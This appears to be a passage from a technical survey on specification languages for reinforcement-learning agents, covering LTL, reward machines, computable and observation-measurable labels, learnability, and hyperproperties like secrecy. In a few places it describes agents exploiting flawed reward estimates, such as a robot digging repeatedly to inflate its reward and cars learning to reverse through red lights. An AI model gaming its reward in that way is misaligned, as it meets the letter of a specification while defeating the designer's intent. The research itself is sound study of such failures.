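Now suppose that any fixed sequence of actions counts as a policy and the actions determine the trace, as when the agent decides at each step whether to work or rest. Every trace then has probability one under the policy that produces it. Two specifications that agree almost surely under every policy must therefore agree on every trace, so LTL again cannot express AVERAGE UPTIME, which is too high in the Borel hierarchy. Mixing does not help, because there are uncountably many action sequences and a distribution can give positive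 probability to only countably many traces.

Replacing the probability with the highest probability that any policy could still achieve doesn't help either. Shafer and colleagues give an example with unrestricted sequences of 0s and 1s, where the requirement is that 1 occurs only finitely often. After any prefix, the sequence could still continue with 0s forever, so the highest achievable probability is always 1. A label based on it is true at every step of every trace, so it can't distinguish traces that meet the requirement from traces that violate it.

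Anyone comparing languages therefore has to state on which traces and for which policies two specifications must agree. If the specification is for training an agent, the policies should include every policy that training could produce. A computer has to be able to store and run those policies, so the mixture covers them all, and the only remaining obstacle is computing the label.

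## Labels that an algorithm can compute from a finite prefix

The label built from a mixture of all computable policies is hard to compute. The obvious method averages over all programs that always produce an action, and no algorithm can recognise exactly those programs. This suggests allowing only computable labels.

A non-anticipating label is computable if a single algorithm, given any prefix, halts and outputs the label's value at the last step of that prefix. It is computable within a time bound T if the algorithm needs at most T(t) units of work for a prefix of t steps. Any labelling code that reads only the past and always finishes computes a computable label, so requiring computability without a time bound hardly limits designers in practice.

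### A program that may or may not halt

Suppose an agent's first action is to submit a program, and nothing it does afterwards matters. (This requires infinitely many possible actions, but with finitely many, the agent could type the program one character at a time.) Let the label "it halts" be true at step 0 if the program eventually stops. The label is non-anticipating because the first step contains the whole program, but it is not computable because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

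Now let p be true at step t if the program halts within t steps. We can compute this label by running the program for t steps. F p then expresses "it halts", and G ¬p expresses "it never halts".

A formula whose only temporal operator is X cannot express "it halts". Its truth depends only on the labels at a fixed number of steps. If it expressed "it halts", we could decide whether any program halts by computing those labels for a trace where the agent submits the program and then does nothing, but no algorithm can decide this for every program. A formula G q with a computable q cannot express "it halts" either. If it did, q would be false at some step for every program that never halts. We could then decide whether a program halts by running it and checking q one step at a time until either the program halted or q was false.

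"It halts on every input" needs GF. Let the inputs be the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t, an algorithm runs the program for t steps on each of the inputs 0 to t (this is called dovetailing). Let the score be the largest n such that the program has halted on all of the inputs 0 to n − 1, and let q be true when the score is higher than it was one step earlier. For example, if the program takes 3 steps on input 0, 10 steps on input 1 and 5 steps on input 2, the score becomes 1 at step 3 and stays there until step 10, when it jumps to at least 3. If the program never halts on input 3, the score stays at 3 forever. The score increases infinitely often exactly when the program halts on every input, so GF q expresses the requirement.

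No formula FG r with a computable label r can express the requirement that the agent submit a program that halts on every input. Suppose that one did. A program can obtain its own code by a standard construction, so we can write a program D that, on input n, computes the values of r on the trace where the agent submits D and then does nothing. D halts once it has found n steps at which r is false. If r is false infinitely often on this trace, D halts on every input, but FG r rejects the trace. If r is false only finitely often, D runs forever on large inputs, but FG r accepts the trace.

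"It halts on all but finitely many inputs" is one level higher. It means that there is an n such that for every input m ≥ n there is a time by which the program has halted on m. "It halts on only finitely many inputs" is easier. It has the form FG p, where p is true at any step that reveals no new halting. The harder requirement allows the program to run forever on only finitely many inputs, and no step ever reveals that an input is one of these.

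No LTL formula over computable labels can express the harder requirement. The argument about Muller automata still applies, because a deterministic automaton that reads computable labels has a computable state. Every LTL formula over these labels is therefore equivalent to a Boolean combination of formulas GF p with computable p, and by a standard theorem of computability theory, no such combination can express the requirement.

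Without the restriction to computable labels, F ok would express all of these requirements, because the first step determines whether each one holds. The Borel hierarchy does not distinguish them, but its counterpart for computable labels, the arithmetical hierarchy, does. Each temporal operator therefore expresses something that no computable label can express in its place.

### Labels that can only be confirmed

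Some labels are semi-decidable, meaning an algorithm can confirm them when they are true but may run forever when they are false. "It halts" is one example.

Under F, semi-decidable labels add no expressive power over computable ones. Given a semi-decidable label r, take an algorithm that confirms r whenever it is true. At step t, run it for t units of work on each prefix seen so far, and let r′ be true if any run confirms r. If r is true at step s and takes k units to confirm, then r′ is true by step s + k. Conversely, r′ is true only if r was true at some step so far, so F r and F r′ hold for the same traces. The same idea works for GF if we make r′ true whenever the algorithm confirms r at a new step.

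G and FG can express more requirements when labels need not be computable. For example, let r be true at step t if the submitted program halts on input t. Then G r expresses "the program halts on every input", which G cannot express with a computable label. FG r expresses "the program halts on all but finitely many inputs", which no LTL formula can express with computable labels.

Waiting also makes time bounds unimportant for these operators. Suppose that computing p at step t takes 2ᵗ units of work. A faster label does only t units of work at step t, evaluating p in order from step 0, and is true if it finds more true values than it did one step earlier. F and GF give the same result for this label as for p, although the label may become true later. Applying the same construction to the negation of p, then negating the resulting label, works for G and FG. Time bounds matter when the timing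 of a label matters, as it does for discounted rewards, which are worth less if they arrive late.

### Counters and stacks are computable too

Markov rewards, reward machines, counting reward automata and pushdown reward machines are equally expressive when the labels can be any that an algorithm can compute from a finite prefix. A machine with finitely many states, a few counters or a stack is itself an algorithm that reads the trace, so its reward at each step is computable. If it can give the rewards ρ₁, …, ρₖ, let the label "reward ρᵢ" be true at exactly the steps where it gives ρᵢ. A Markov reward that reads these k computable labels gives the same reward as the machine at every step.

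A memory bound helps, provided that the label's algorithm reads each step once and cannot go back, but a polynomial time bound does not, because running a counter or a stack takes very little time. To check BALANCED RETURNS, the algorithm has to remember how many tools are out, which after a million steps is a number up to a million and takes 20 bits. To check that someone leaves a maze by exactly the path they took in, it has to remember the whole path. If there are two ways to go at every step, a million steps can produce 2^1,000,000 different paths, each with its own correct way back, so the algorithm needs a million bits.

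The ranking therefore depends on how fast the memory of a label may grow:

| Memory of a label after t steps | Markov rewards tie with | Still stronger |
|---|---|---|
| constant | reward machines | machines with counters or a stack |
| proportional to log t | reward machines and machines with counters | machines with a stack |
| proportional to t | all of these | none of these |

In the middle row, a machine may perform only a fixed number of counter or stack operations per step. Without this limit, a machine with two counters could simulate any program by performing a great many operations per step.

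### What an agent can learn from finitely many samples

An agent in training also sees only finite prefixes. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked which LTL formulas an agent can learn to satisfy with a standard guarantee called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). For any ε and δ, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the bound must hold for every environment and every labelling of its states.

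They proved that the learnable formulas are exactly those with a bounded horizon, which rules out all 55 of Spot's common patterns.

The proof uses a pair of environments, each with a waiting state and two actions. Either action takes the agent out of the waiting state with probability p. In the first environment, action 1 leads to a good state and action 2 to a bad one. In the second, the actions are swapped. The agent cannot leave the good or the bad state except by restarting while it collects samples. The formula is F good.

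Suppose a policy eventually leaves by action 1 with probability x, and therefore by action 2 with probability 1 − x. It reaches the good state with probability x in the first environment and 1 − x in the second. The best possible probability is 1 in both, so if ε is below 1/2, no policy is good enough in both. If the algorithm has never seen an exit, its samples look the same in the two environments, and in at least one of them it fails with probability at least 1/2. The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the chance of failure down to δ, the algorithm therefore needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

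N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The algorithm is not given p, and p can be arbitrarily small, so no finite number of samples is enough for every environment.

Other formulas lead to the same problem under a suitable labelling. For GF dock, the labelling makes "dock" true in the waiting and good states and false in the bad state. The agent then satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches the good state. Yang and colleagues show how to find such a labelling for every formula without a bounded horizon. They also tested existing learning algorithms on the two environments with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the algorithms needed more samples as p got smaller.

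The theorem uses labels that each depend on a single state, but the same limit holds for all non-anticipating labels. A formula whose only operator is X depends on a bounded prefix, however much computation its labels require. If a label could depend on arbitrarily distant future states, the one-word formula "ok" could stand for F good. It would look like a bounded-horizon formula but be no easier for the agent to learn than F good.

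A designer can avoid the theorem's limit by assuming more about the environment. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, for example, the lower bound no longer goes to infinity. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that gives a guarantee in this case.

Another way is to change the objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, study objectives that give each trace a number. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two traces that agree for H steps receive numbers within ε of each other. They prove that every such objective is learnable from finitely many samples if the algorithm can consult an oracle for the objective's values. If a program can compute the objective to any desired accuracy, the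 program can also find H, and the agent can learn without an oracle. (This time their definition of learnable does not require the number of samples to be polynomial.)

Discounted reward machines meet both conditions. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the steps after the first 917 change the return by less than 0.01 in total. The learning algorithm can ignore those later steps, treat each history of up to 917 steps as a separate state, and use a known method for tasks of fixed length. Since even two actions allow 2⁹¹⁷ sequences of that length, the theorem guarantees that learning is possible in principle, but not that it is practical.

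The same reasoning applies to counters and stacks, so learnability in this sense does not distinguish them from ordinary reward machines either. However, it distinguishes non-anticipating labels from computable ones. If rewards are bounded, discounted rewards over non-anticipating labels are uniformly continuous, but an agent may be unable to compute them without an oracle.

A yes-or-no requirement is uniformly continuous only if it has a bounded horizon, since otherwise two traces can share an arbitrarily long prefix and still receive 0 and 1. Several learning methods therefore replace an LTL formula with a discounted objective that approaches it as the discounts approach 1. Yang and colleagues show that one such objective is learnable for any fixed discounts. The agent then has a guarantee for the discounted objective but still has none for the formula itself.

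Long-run averages are not continuous, because for any H, what happens after step H can move the average from 0 to 1. They can still represent LTL objectives. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* credits Le and colleagues (2024) with a translation from LTL into average rewards produced by finite-memory reward machines. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) aims for asymptotic optimality, a guarantee about the limit of learning that doesn't bound the number of samples.

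### Encodings that contain the answer

An algorithm reads a description of the trace, so an odd way of writing that description can make an uncomputable label computable. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro raised this problem for numbers in 1982. *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers* (Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels, 2022) explains it with a set X of numbers that no algorithm can decide, such as the code numbers of the programs that halt. List the members of X as a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and all other numbers as b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on. Let the numeral for 2n stand for aₙ and the numeral for 2n + 1 stand for bₙ. We can then tell whether a number is in X by checking whether its numeral is even.

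Copeland and Proudfoot (*Deviant Encodings*, 2003) describe several related tricks by which a Turing machine can "solve" the halting problem. Rescorla (*Church’s Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, 2007) notes that any function with finitely many values is computable in some notation. A label has only two values, and with finitely many states and actions we can list all prefixes, so every non-anticipating label is computable under some encoding of prefixes. Requiring labels to be computable therefore excludes none of them if the designer may choose the encoding to suit the requirement.

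Requiring a function to be computable in every notation would be far too strict. Rescorla cites a theorem of Shapiro's that only functions that differ from a constant function or the identity in finitely many places pass. Shapiro instead accepts a notation if an algorithm can turn the numeral for any n into the numeral for n + 1. The notation built from X fails this test. If it passed, we could decide X by applying the algorithm n times to the numeral for 0 to get the numeral for n, then checking whether that numeral is even.

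*Relatively Acceptable Notation* (Bazhenov and Kalociński, 2022) points out that an algorithm may be able to tell which of two numerals stands for the larger number but not whether one comes immediately after the other. For example, arrange tokens in the order c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, and for each program n that halts, insert an extra token between cₙ and cₙ₊₁ that records when the program halted. Let the tokens in this order stand for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Comparing two tokens is easy, but cₙ₊₁ comes immediately after cₙ only if program n never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every n.

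Rescorla favors requiring that a mechanical procedure can determine which number a numeral stands for. He argues that this makes Turing's analysis of computable functions on numbers circular, because the requirement already uses the idea of a computable function. Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing in *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability* (2010). According to Shapiro and colleagues, Copeland and Proudfoot propose that a human calculator could do any numerical calculation equally well in unary notation, which writes n as n strokes. *The dependence of computability on numerical notations* instead accepts that computability is relative, because which notations are acceptable depends on our interests and abilities.

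The circularity is a problem for defining computability, but comparing specification languages only requires a test for encodings of states, which can take that definition for granted. Shapiro's test can be adapted by replacing the step from n to n + 1 with a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the current state and action. If the environment is deterministic, every state is reachable from a known start state, and each of two encodings has a simulator, then a program can translate states from the first encoding to the second. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the state in the first simulator, then runs the same actions in the second. Because the translation is computable, both encodings make the same labels computable. An encoding that contains answers to the halting problem fails the test if the environment has an ordinary simulator.

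Even this test is unnecessary if there are only finitely many states and the encoding gives each state a fixed code, because a program can store the translation between two such encodings as a finite table. With finitely many states, an encoding can therefore make an uncomputable label computable only if the code it gives a state depends on the history.

Fixing one encoding for all requirements also limits how much the encoding can add. An encoding that makes an uncomputable function computable also makes some computable functions uncomputable, as the notation built from X does with adding 1. No one-to-one encoding makes Turing machines equivalent to a model that computes strictly more. There is no such guarantee for weaker models. *Comparing Computational Power* describes a model that computes only some of the computable functions but can simulate all of them through an encoding. If we call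 one model stronger when it computes more functions, and call two models equal when each can simulate the other, then this model is both weaker than Turing machines and equal to them. Rankings of specification languages have the same problem if they switch between a fixed labelling and a free choice of labels.

Raw state descriptions avoid most of these problems. Rescorla argues that strings of symbols, unlike numbers, need no further encoding, because a string's identity determines how it is written. Camera images and stored joint angles reach the labelling code as strings. Someone comparing specification languages can therefore define computable labels as functions of those strings, provided they fix the strings' format before anyone chooses a requirement.

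The format still affects how much time and memory it takes to compute a label. *Honest Computability and Complexity* gives the example of deciding whether a number is even, which takes constant time if the number is in binary with the last digit first, but not if it is in base 3. Similarly, if each state description includes the number of tools currently out, computing the label "balanced" takes no memory. The same labels can therefore be computable in two simulators even though different labels meet a given time or memory bound in each.

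## Labels determined by what is observed

HIDDEN LEAK requires that the pump never run while a certain valve leaks. Its label "leak" passes all the restrictions so far, since it needs no memory, does not depend on the future, and a simulator can compute it by looking up one variable. But an operator standing next to the real pump cannot tell whether the valve is leaking. We can exclude such labels by requiring every label to be observation-measurable, which means that the observations determine its value. Traces that look alike then receive the same labels.

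### Functions of the observation history

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) hides the state from the agent. At each step, the agent receives only an observation oₜ, such as a sensor reading, whose probability depends on the state. If we store the latest observation in the state, each trace τ determines an observation history

Obs(τ) = o₀ a₀ o₁ a₁ o₂ …

The history includes the actions because the agent knows what it did.

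A label is observation-measurable if any two traces with the same observation history have the same label value at every step. The label value of a trace τ at step t is then gₜ(Obs(τ)), where gₜ(h) is the value at step t for any trace with history h. The Doob–Dynkin lemma generalizes this fact. Probability theory represents the information in the observations as the collection of events that the observations determine. By the lemma, a quantity depends only on this information exactly when it is a measurable function of the observations.

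The definition allows a label to depend on later observations. Suppose a technician opens the valve every evening and records when it leaked that day. "Leak" is then observation-measurable, and it is non-anticipating because it describes the current state. But its value in the morning is unknown until the evening. A label that has to be available at step t must be a function of the observations up to step t, which is a stronger condition than observation-measurability and non-anticipation together.

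### The two-worlds test

If two traces have the same observation history but only one meets a requirement, no formula over observation-measurable labels expresses that requirement.

Every observation-measurable label has the same value at each step of both traces, so the two traces have the same word. Whether a formula holds depends only on the word, so the formula accepts both traces or rejects both, and it is wrong about one of them.

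This argument does not depend on the temporal operators, so it also applies to richer logics and to automata with counters or a stack. It covers reward machines too, because the same labels produce the same rewards and therefore the same return. The only exceptions are languages that bypass the labels, such as the general kind of reward machine, which outputs reward functions over raw states.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states. The environment starts in either state with equal probability and stays there, and the agent always receives the same observation. Each state has its own correct action, which earns a reward of 1. One possible requirement is that the agent's first action be correct. If the agent chooses the same action in both states, the two traces look identical, but only one meets this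 requirement.

Conversely, suppose a requirement passes the test because no such pair of traces exists. Then the label "ok", true throughout every acceptable trace and false throughout every other, is observation-measurable, and all the usual languages can use it to express the requirement. Observation-measurability therefore limits which requirements are expressible, but on its own it limits all these languages equally. They differ again when we combine it with other restrictions. For example, if the agent can see the dock and labels may use only the observations so far, expressing ENDLESS DOCKING still requires GF, by the same proofs as before.

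### A sensor that is right 95% of the time

HIDDEN LEAK as stated has no sensor for the valve. Suppose the valve leaks with probability 0.1, and we install a sensor that is right 95% of the time, whether or not the valve leaks. In each run, the sensor gives one reading, and the agent then decides whether to run the pump. The valve's condition does not change during a run.

In 1,000 runs, we expect the following:

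| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve leaks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Valve is sound | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The chance of a leak is therefore 95/140 (about 0.68) after an alarm and 5/860 (about 0.006) without one. The alarm is much less reliable than "right 95% of the time" suggests because sound valves are much more common than leaking ones.

The requirement fails the two-worlds test. If the sensor gives an alarm and the agent runs the pump, the valve may be leaking or sound, and the observations are the same in both cases. Under a policy that sometimes runs the pump after an alarm, both cases have positive probability, so no formula can agree with the requirement even almost surely.

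We can check this directly, since only four true-or-false labels depend on the reading alone. As a substitute for "leak", the always-true label is wrong in 90% of runs, the always-false label in 10%, "alarm" in 5%, and the negation of "alarm" in 95%. The best available formula is G ¬(pump ∧ alarm), which rejects some harmless runs and accepts some harmful ones.

### Paying for the probability of success

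A reward can take values other than 0 and 1, so a designer can use it to recover the probability of meeting the requirement, which no formula can do. Let g(h) be the conditional probability that a finished run met the requirement, given its observation history h. If the designer gives a reward of g(h) at the end of the run, then for every policy that acts on observations alone, the expected reward equals the probability of meeting the requirement.

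We prove this for runs of a fixed finite length with finitely many possible traces. The probability of a trace τ with history h under a policy π is a product

A(h) · B(τ)

where A(h) multiplies the probabilities with which π chose each action, and B(τ) multiplies the environment's probabilities for the starting state, the transitions and the observations. A depends only on h because the policy sees nothing else. In the conditional probability, A(h) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

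g(h) = (sum of B(τ) over acceptable traces with history h) / (sum of B(τ) over all traces with history h)

So g is the same for every such policy. The history h has probability A(h) times the denominator. Multiplying this by g(h) leaves A(h) times the numerator, which is the probability that the run has history h and is acceptable. Adding up over all h gives the probability of meeting the requirement. (For infinite traces, integrals replace the sums.)

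In the valve example, g is 0.321 if the agent runs the pump after an alarm, 0.994 if it runs the pump without an alarm, and 1 if it leaves the pump off. The table compares the expected payment with the probability of satisfying G ¬(pump ∧ alarm):

| Policy | Chance of meeting HIDDEN LEAK | Expected payment | Chance of satisfying the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run the pump | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.860 |
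| Run it only after an alarm | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.860 |
| Run it only without an alarm | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Run it exactly when the valve is sound | 1 | 0.964 | 0.955 |

The last policy uses the valve's true condition, so the theorem does not apply to it, and the payment is too low.

A Markov reward over the labels "alarm" and "pump" can assign these rewards, but no formula over observation-measurable labels can match the second column for the first three policies. A formula must either accept all runs in which the agent runs the pump after an alarm or reject them all, which amounts to replacing 0.321 with 1 or 0. Rewards therefore have an advantage over formulas here, provided we compare expected scores.

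This advantage also disappears if the labelling code can use random numbers. Suppose the code draws a number between 0 and 1 after the run and sets the label "pass" to true if the number is below g(h). The formula F pass then holds with probability g(h), so its overall probability is correct for every policy that acts on observations alone.

The difference between "alarm" and the graded payment can matter a great deal. Suppose the agent gains 1 by running the pump but loses 1,000 if it does so while the valve leaks. Even when there is no alarm, running the pump has an expected loss of 5.8, which exceeds the gain of 1, so the agent should leave it off. If the designer applies the 1,000 penalty only after an alarm, the agent will run the pump whenever there is no alarm. It then gains an average of 0.86 per run from pumping but causes an average loss of 5.

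### What the designer needs to know about the environment

The designer needs the environment's probabilities to calculate g, but not the agent's policy, because the run is already over. The label "likely" in the earlier argument about probability one depended on the policy because it was a prediction about the rest of the run.

Errors in the assumed probabilities cause errors in the reward. If valves actually leak in 30% of runs, an agent that always runs the pump meets the requirement with probability 0.70, but its rewards, calculated from the assumed 10% leak rate, average 0.78.

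The designer also has to know how the steps depend on each other. Suppose the agent runs the pump for two steps and the sensor gives an alarm at both. Each alarm on its own means a 0.68 chance of a leak, but the chance that the agent violated the requirement could be any of the following:

- 0.976, if the valve's condition never changes and the sensor's errors are independent.
- 0.679, if the valve's condition never changes and the sensor repeats the same error.
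- 0.897, if the valve's condition and the sensor's error are both drawn afresh at each step.

If the valve's condition never changes and independent readings continue forever, the condition can almost surely be determined from the observations, because the fraction of alarms tends to 0.95 or 0.05. Let "mostly" be true when more than half of the readings so far were alarms. The formula G ¬pump ∨ FG ¬mostly agrees with HIDDEN LEAK almost surely, but the two-worlds test still shows that they disagree on some trace.

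### Who has to read the label

Whether HIDDEN LEAK is expressible depends on whose observations determine the labels. A designer who scores runs in a simulator can read the valve's condition directly, and one who takes the valve apart after each run can tell when it leaked. Both can express the requirement exactly as G ¬(pump ∧ leak), so the restriction to observation-measurable labels excludes nothing they need.

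A monitor on the real pump can observe only the sensor readings and the pump's controls. It can report a probability, or it can check a stricter requirement. No reading rules out a leak, so an observation history guarantees HIDDEN LEAK only if the pump never runs. The weakest checkable requirement that implies HIDDEN LEAK is therefore G ¬pump. No reading proves a leak either, so the monitor can never confirm a violation of HIDDEN LEAK.

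A designer can use a label in a specification even if the agent cannot read it, but letting the agent read it can change the best policy. Li and colleagues prove that this makes no difference if the agent already observes the full state, since it could then work out the label from its observations. It can make a difference in a POMDP. In their two-state example, an agent without the label can only guess and earns 1/2 per step on average. With a label that is true in only one of the states, it can earn 1 at every step after the first. Similarly, an agent that sees "leak" can safely run the pump in 90% of runs, whereas one that sees only the alarm has to leave the pump off to be certain of meeting the requirement.

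Rewards can also reveal a label. In the two-state example, the agent can infer which state it is in from a single reward. Li and colleagues assume that true rewards are available only during training, and their trained policies choose actions without using past rewards. During training, the designer can therefore use labels that neither the agent nor anyone else can read after deployment.

### Reward machines with noisy labels

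Research on this setting builds on *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which studies reward machines whose labelling function is hidden from the agent. The agent knows the machine but has to estimate which state the machine is in.

Their examples include two different kinds of uncertainty. In a mining task, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite. It knows its position, and each square always yields the same mineral, so "gold" is observation-measurable even though the robot does not know the function from positions to labels. In a driving task, the agent has only a forward-facing camera and cannot see the traffic light when it reverses through the intersection. Whether it ran a red light is then not a function of its observations, so the task fails the two-worlds test.

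One way to estimate the machine's state is to treat each label as true if its probability is at least 1/2. If the light is green more often than red, this method never counts a reversing car as having run a red light. In the experiments, agents that used this method learned to reverse through the intersection.

Another method keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it as if the labels at different steps were independent. Li and colleagues show how this fails for a cleaning robot that cannot see into the kitchen, where the dishes are already clean with probability 1/3. After the robot has waited outside for ten steps, the method calculates the probability that the dishes were clean at some step as 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.98. The correct answer is still 1/3, because the dishes do not change while the robot waits. The mining robot can exploit the same mistake by digging repeatedly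 in one square. If it assigns a probability of 0.3 to the square containing gold, digging twice raises its estimate to 0.51.

The 2024 paper identifies another problem that remains even if the label probabilities are as good as the observations allow. Suppose a reward machine moves permanently to a new state when a hidden fact is true, and the agent initially gives that fact a probability of 1/2. If the next observation shows that the fact was false all along, the probability that the machine has moved should drop to 0. The independent method cannot lower it because the machine has no transition back.

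Li and colleagues instead train a recurrent neural network to predict the machine's state from the whole observation history. The correct prediction is the state's probability given that history, which, like g, does not depend on the policy. In 2024 they tested this method on the mining, driving and kitchen tasks and on a simulated robot car that had to touch a pillar of a named colour. Agents using it learned about as fast as an agent with the true labels and reached similar returns, while agents that had memory but did not use the reward machine made little progress. But for every task except mining, the network needed training data with the true machine states, which came from 2,000 episodes per task. A network trained for one reward machine also does not transfer to another.

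Li and colleagues also prove that replacing one label detector with another never changes the best achievable return, as long as the detectors read only the observation history. An agent with enough computing power could work out any detector's output itself. A better detector therefore makes learning easier but does not help with a requirement that fails the two-worlds test.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* goes further by learning the reward machine itself from noisy labels. It assumes that the true labels preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. Sensor readings may not, since two runs can produce the same readings even though the agent picked up coffee in only one. The paper also assumes that the agent always learns whether an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal, for example from a human supervisor. Because the reward is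 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise, these signals reveal the true reward. Once we count them as observations, the task passes the two-worlds test.

The system, Prob-IRM, starts from the same kind of calculation as the valve example. In one office grid, 2 of 108 cells have coffee. If a sensor that is right 99% of the time detects coffee, the probability that coffee is there is 0.65. At each step, the agent's reward is the increase in the probability that it has succeeded, minus the increase in the probability that it has failed. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final probability of success minus that of failure. By the averaging argument, the expected total is correct if the probabilities are correct.

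But Prob-IRM uses the independent method to update them. If the agent stays in the same cell and the sensor detects coffee twice more, the estimate rises from 0.65 to 0.96, which the paper attributes to treating repeated labels as new evidence. This also inflates the reward for a later delivery. The paper reports that the problem had little effect in its experiments.

In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first thing the agent had to find were noisy. Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a correct, handwritten reward machine on two of the three office tasks, even when a detection was right only 80% of the time. On the third task, which required visiting four locations in order, it succeeded when detections were right 90% of the time but did worse at 80%. An earlier learning method that ignores noise did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

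In the coffee task, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one when every relevant sensor was noisy. With the handwritten machine, small probabilities of having already delivered the coffee accumulated at each step and could end the episode too early, while the learned machine slowed this accumulation. The machine that correctly defines the task over true labels is therefore not always the best one to run on noisy labels.

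The coffee task also shows how much the choice of cut-off matters. Detections were right 80% of the time. Counting a label as true when its probability was above 0.7 worked well, but with a cut-off of 0.9 the agent ignored every detection and learned nothing. In the valve example, even a cut-off of 0.7 would make the agent ignore every alarm.

*RM-VLM* adds information about which labels can be true together. The system gets its labels from a vision-language model and combines the model's error rates for each label with a prior that depends on the reward machine's state. An implausible combination of labels therefore influences the estimate less than it would if the system used the predicted labels alone.

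## Labels that depend on the policy or on other possible traces

To learn a secret from a system's visible behaviour, an observer must know what the system would have done if the secret had been different. A label computed from a single trace, even the whole trace, cannot provide this information, but a label whose value also depends on which other traces are possible could. In a fixed environment, which traces are possible depends on the agent's policy.

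Suppose, for example, that an agent privately sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then sets a public switch to 0 or 1. We can write each trace as two digits, the secret followed by the switch. Under the policy "coin", the agent sets the switch at random, so the possible traces are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Under the policy "copy", it sets the switch to match the secret, so the possible traces are 00 and 11. Coin satisfies SECRECY because the switch can end up in either position whatever the secret is, but copy violates it because the switch always matches the secret.

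### Why SECRECY is not a trace requirement

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) model a system as the set of all traces it can produce. The system satisfies a trace requirement R if all its traces are in R. A hyperproperty is a set of systems, and therefore a set of sets of traces, so it can accept or reject a system as a whole. Every trace requirement R gives a hyperproperty, which is the set of systems that satisfy R.

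No trace requirement expresses the hyperproperty SECRECY. Suppose some R did. Coin satisfies SECRECY, so R would have to contain all four traces. But both of copy's traces are among those four, so copy would also satisfy R, even though it reveals the secret.

Engineers often start from a loose design and remove options until a program is left. Removing traces cannot break a trace requirement, but Clarkson and Schneider point out that it can break a hyperproperty. For example, a design that allows any output may keep a secret even though a program that fits the design leaks it.

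A stricter version of SECRECY requires the public inputs alone to determine the visible behaviour. It rejects coin, so the proof must change slightly. A policy that always sets the switch to 0 has the traces 00 and 10, and one that always sets it to 1 has 01 and 11. Both satisfy the strict version, so R would again have to contain all four traces and would therefore accept copy.

Some requirements depend on how probable the traces are, which the set of possible traces leaves out. Suppose the agent chooses with equal probability between setting the switch to 0, setting it to 1 and copying the secret. All four traces are possible, as they are under coin, but the switch now matches the secret with probability 2/3. Probabilistic noninterference, which Clarkson and Schneider also treat as a hyperproperty, requires each visible behaviour to have the same probability whatever the secret is, so coin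 satisfies it but this policy does not.

Hyperproperties also arise outside security. An example is "the average response time over all runs is at most one second", since a run with an average of four seconds may be acceptable if enough other runs are fast. A limit on the average within each run would be a trace requirement. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, give the example of a robot that must always be able to reach a location D. LTL cannot express this, because a trace in which the robot never goes to D does not show whether it could have.

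### Letting a label depend on the policy

Suppose the label "ok" is true at every step of every trace if the system satisfies SECRECY, and false at every step otherwise. The formula ok then expresses SECRECY, and a label defined in the same way can express any other hyperproperty. This is the triviality argument applied to whole systems instead of single traces.

The definition of a label implicitly requires its value to be a function of the trace alone. The label "ok" breaks this condition, because coin and copy share the trace 11, but "ok" is true on it under coin and false under copy. The label "likely" also broke it whenever the designer recalculated "likely" for a new policy.

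Some labels that violate the condition are still informative. Let "exposed" be true once an observer who knows the policy can be certain of the secret. On the trace 11, this label becomes true under copy and stays false under coin. For a one-bit secret, G ¬exposed expresses SECRECY, and a reader can understand what it requires.

*Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2021) describes how to define such a label inside a logic. An agent knows a fact at some step if the fact holds on every possible trace that has looked the same to the agent so far. To express this, we add a new proposition for "the agent knows this" and a formula that allows it to be true only where this definition holds. The formula mentions only ordinary labels and quantifies over the system's traces, so it shows explicitly that the new label depends on other traces.

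### Running two copies side by side

A designer can often avoid such labels. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, which extends LTL with "for every trace" and "there is a trace". Its labels still depend only on the state, and the formula compares the traces. If a formula uses only "for every trace", we can check it as an ordinary trace requirement by self-composition.

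Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, applied the method to programs. One form of it runs a program and then a second copy with renamed variables. Another runs the copies in parallel, so that two traces t and t′ of the original system become a single trace of pairs:

(t₀, t′₀) (t₁, t′₁) (t₂, t′₂) …

Suppose a system receives public requests and secret inputs, and sends public replies. For SECRECY, we run two copies and let the secret inputs differ. The label "same request" is true at a step if both copies receive the same request there, and "same reply" is true if both send the same reply. The requirement on the pair is

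G same request → G same reply

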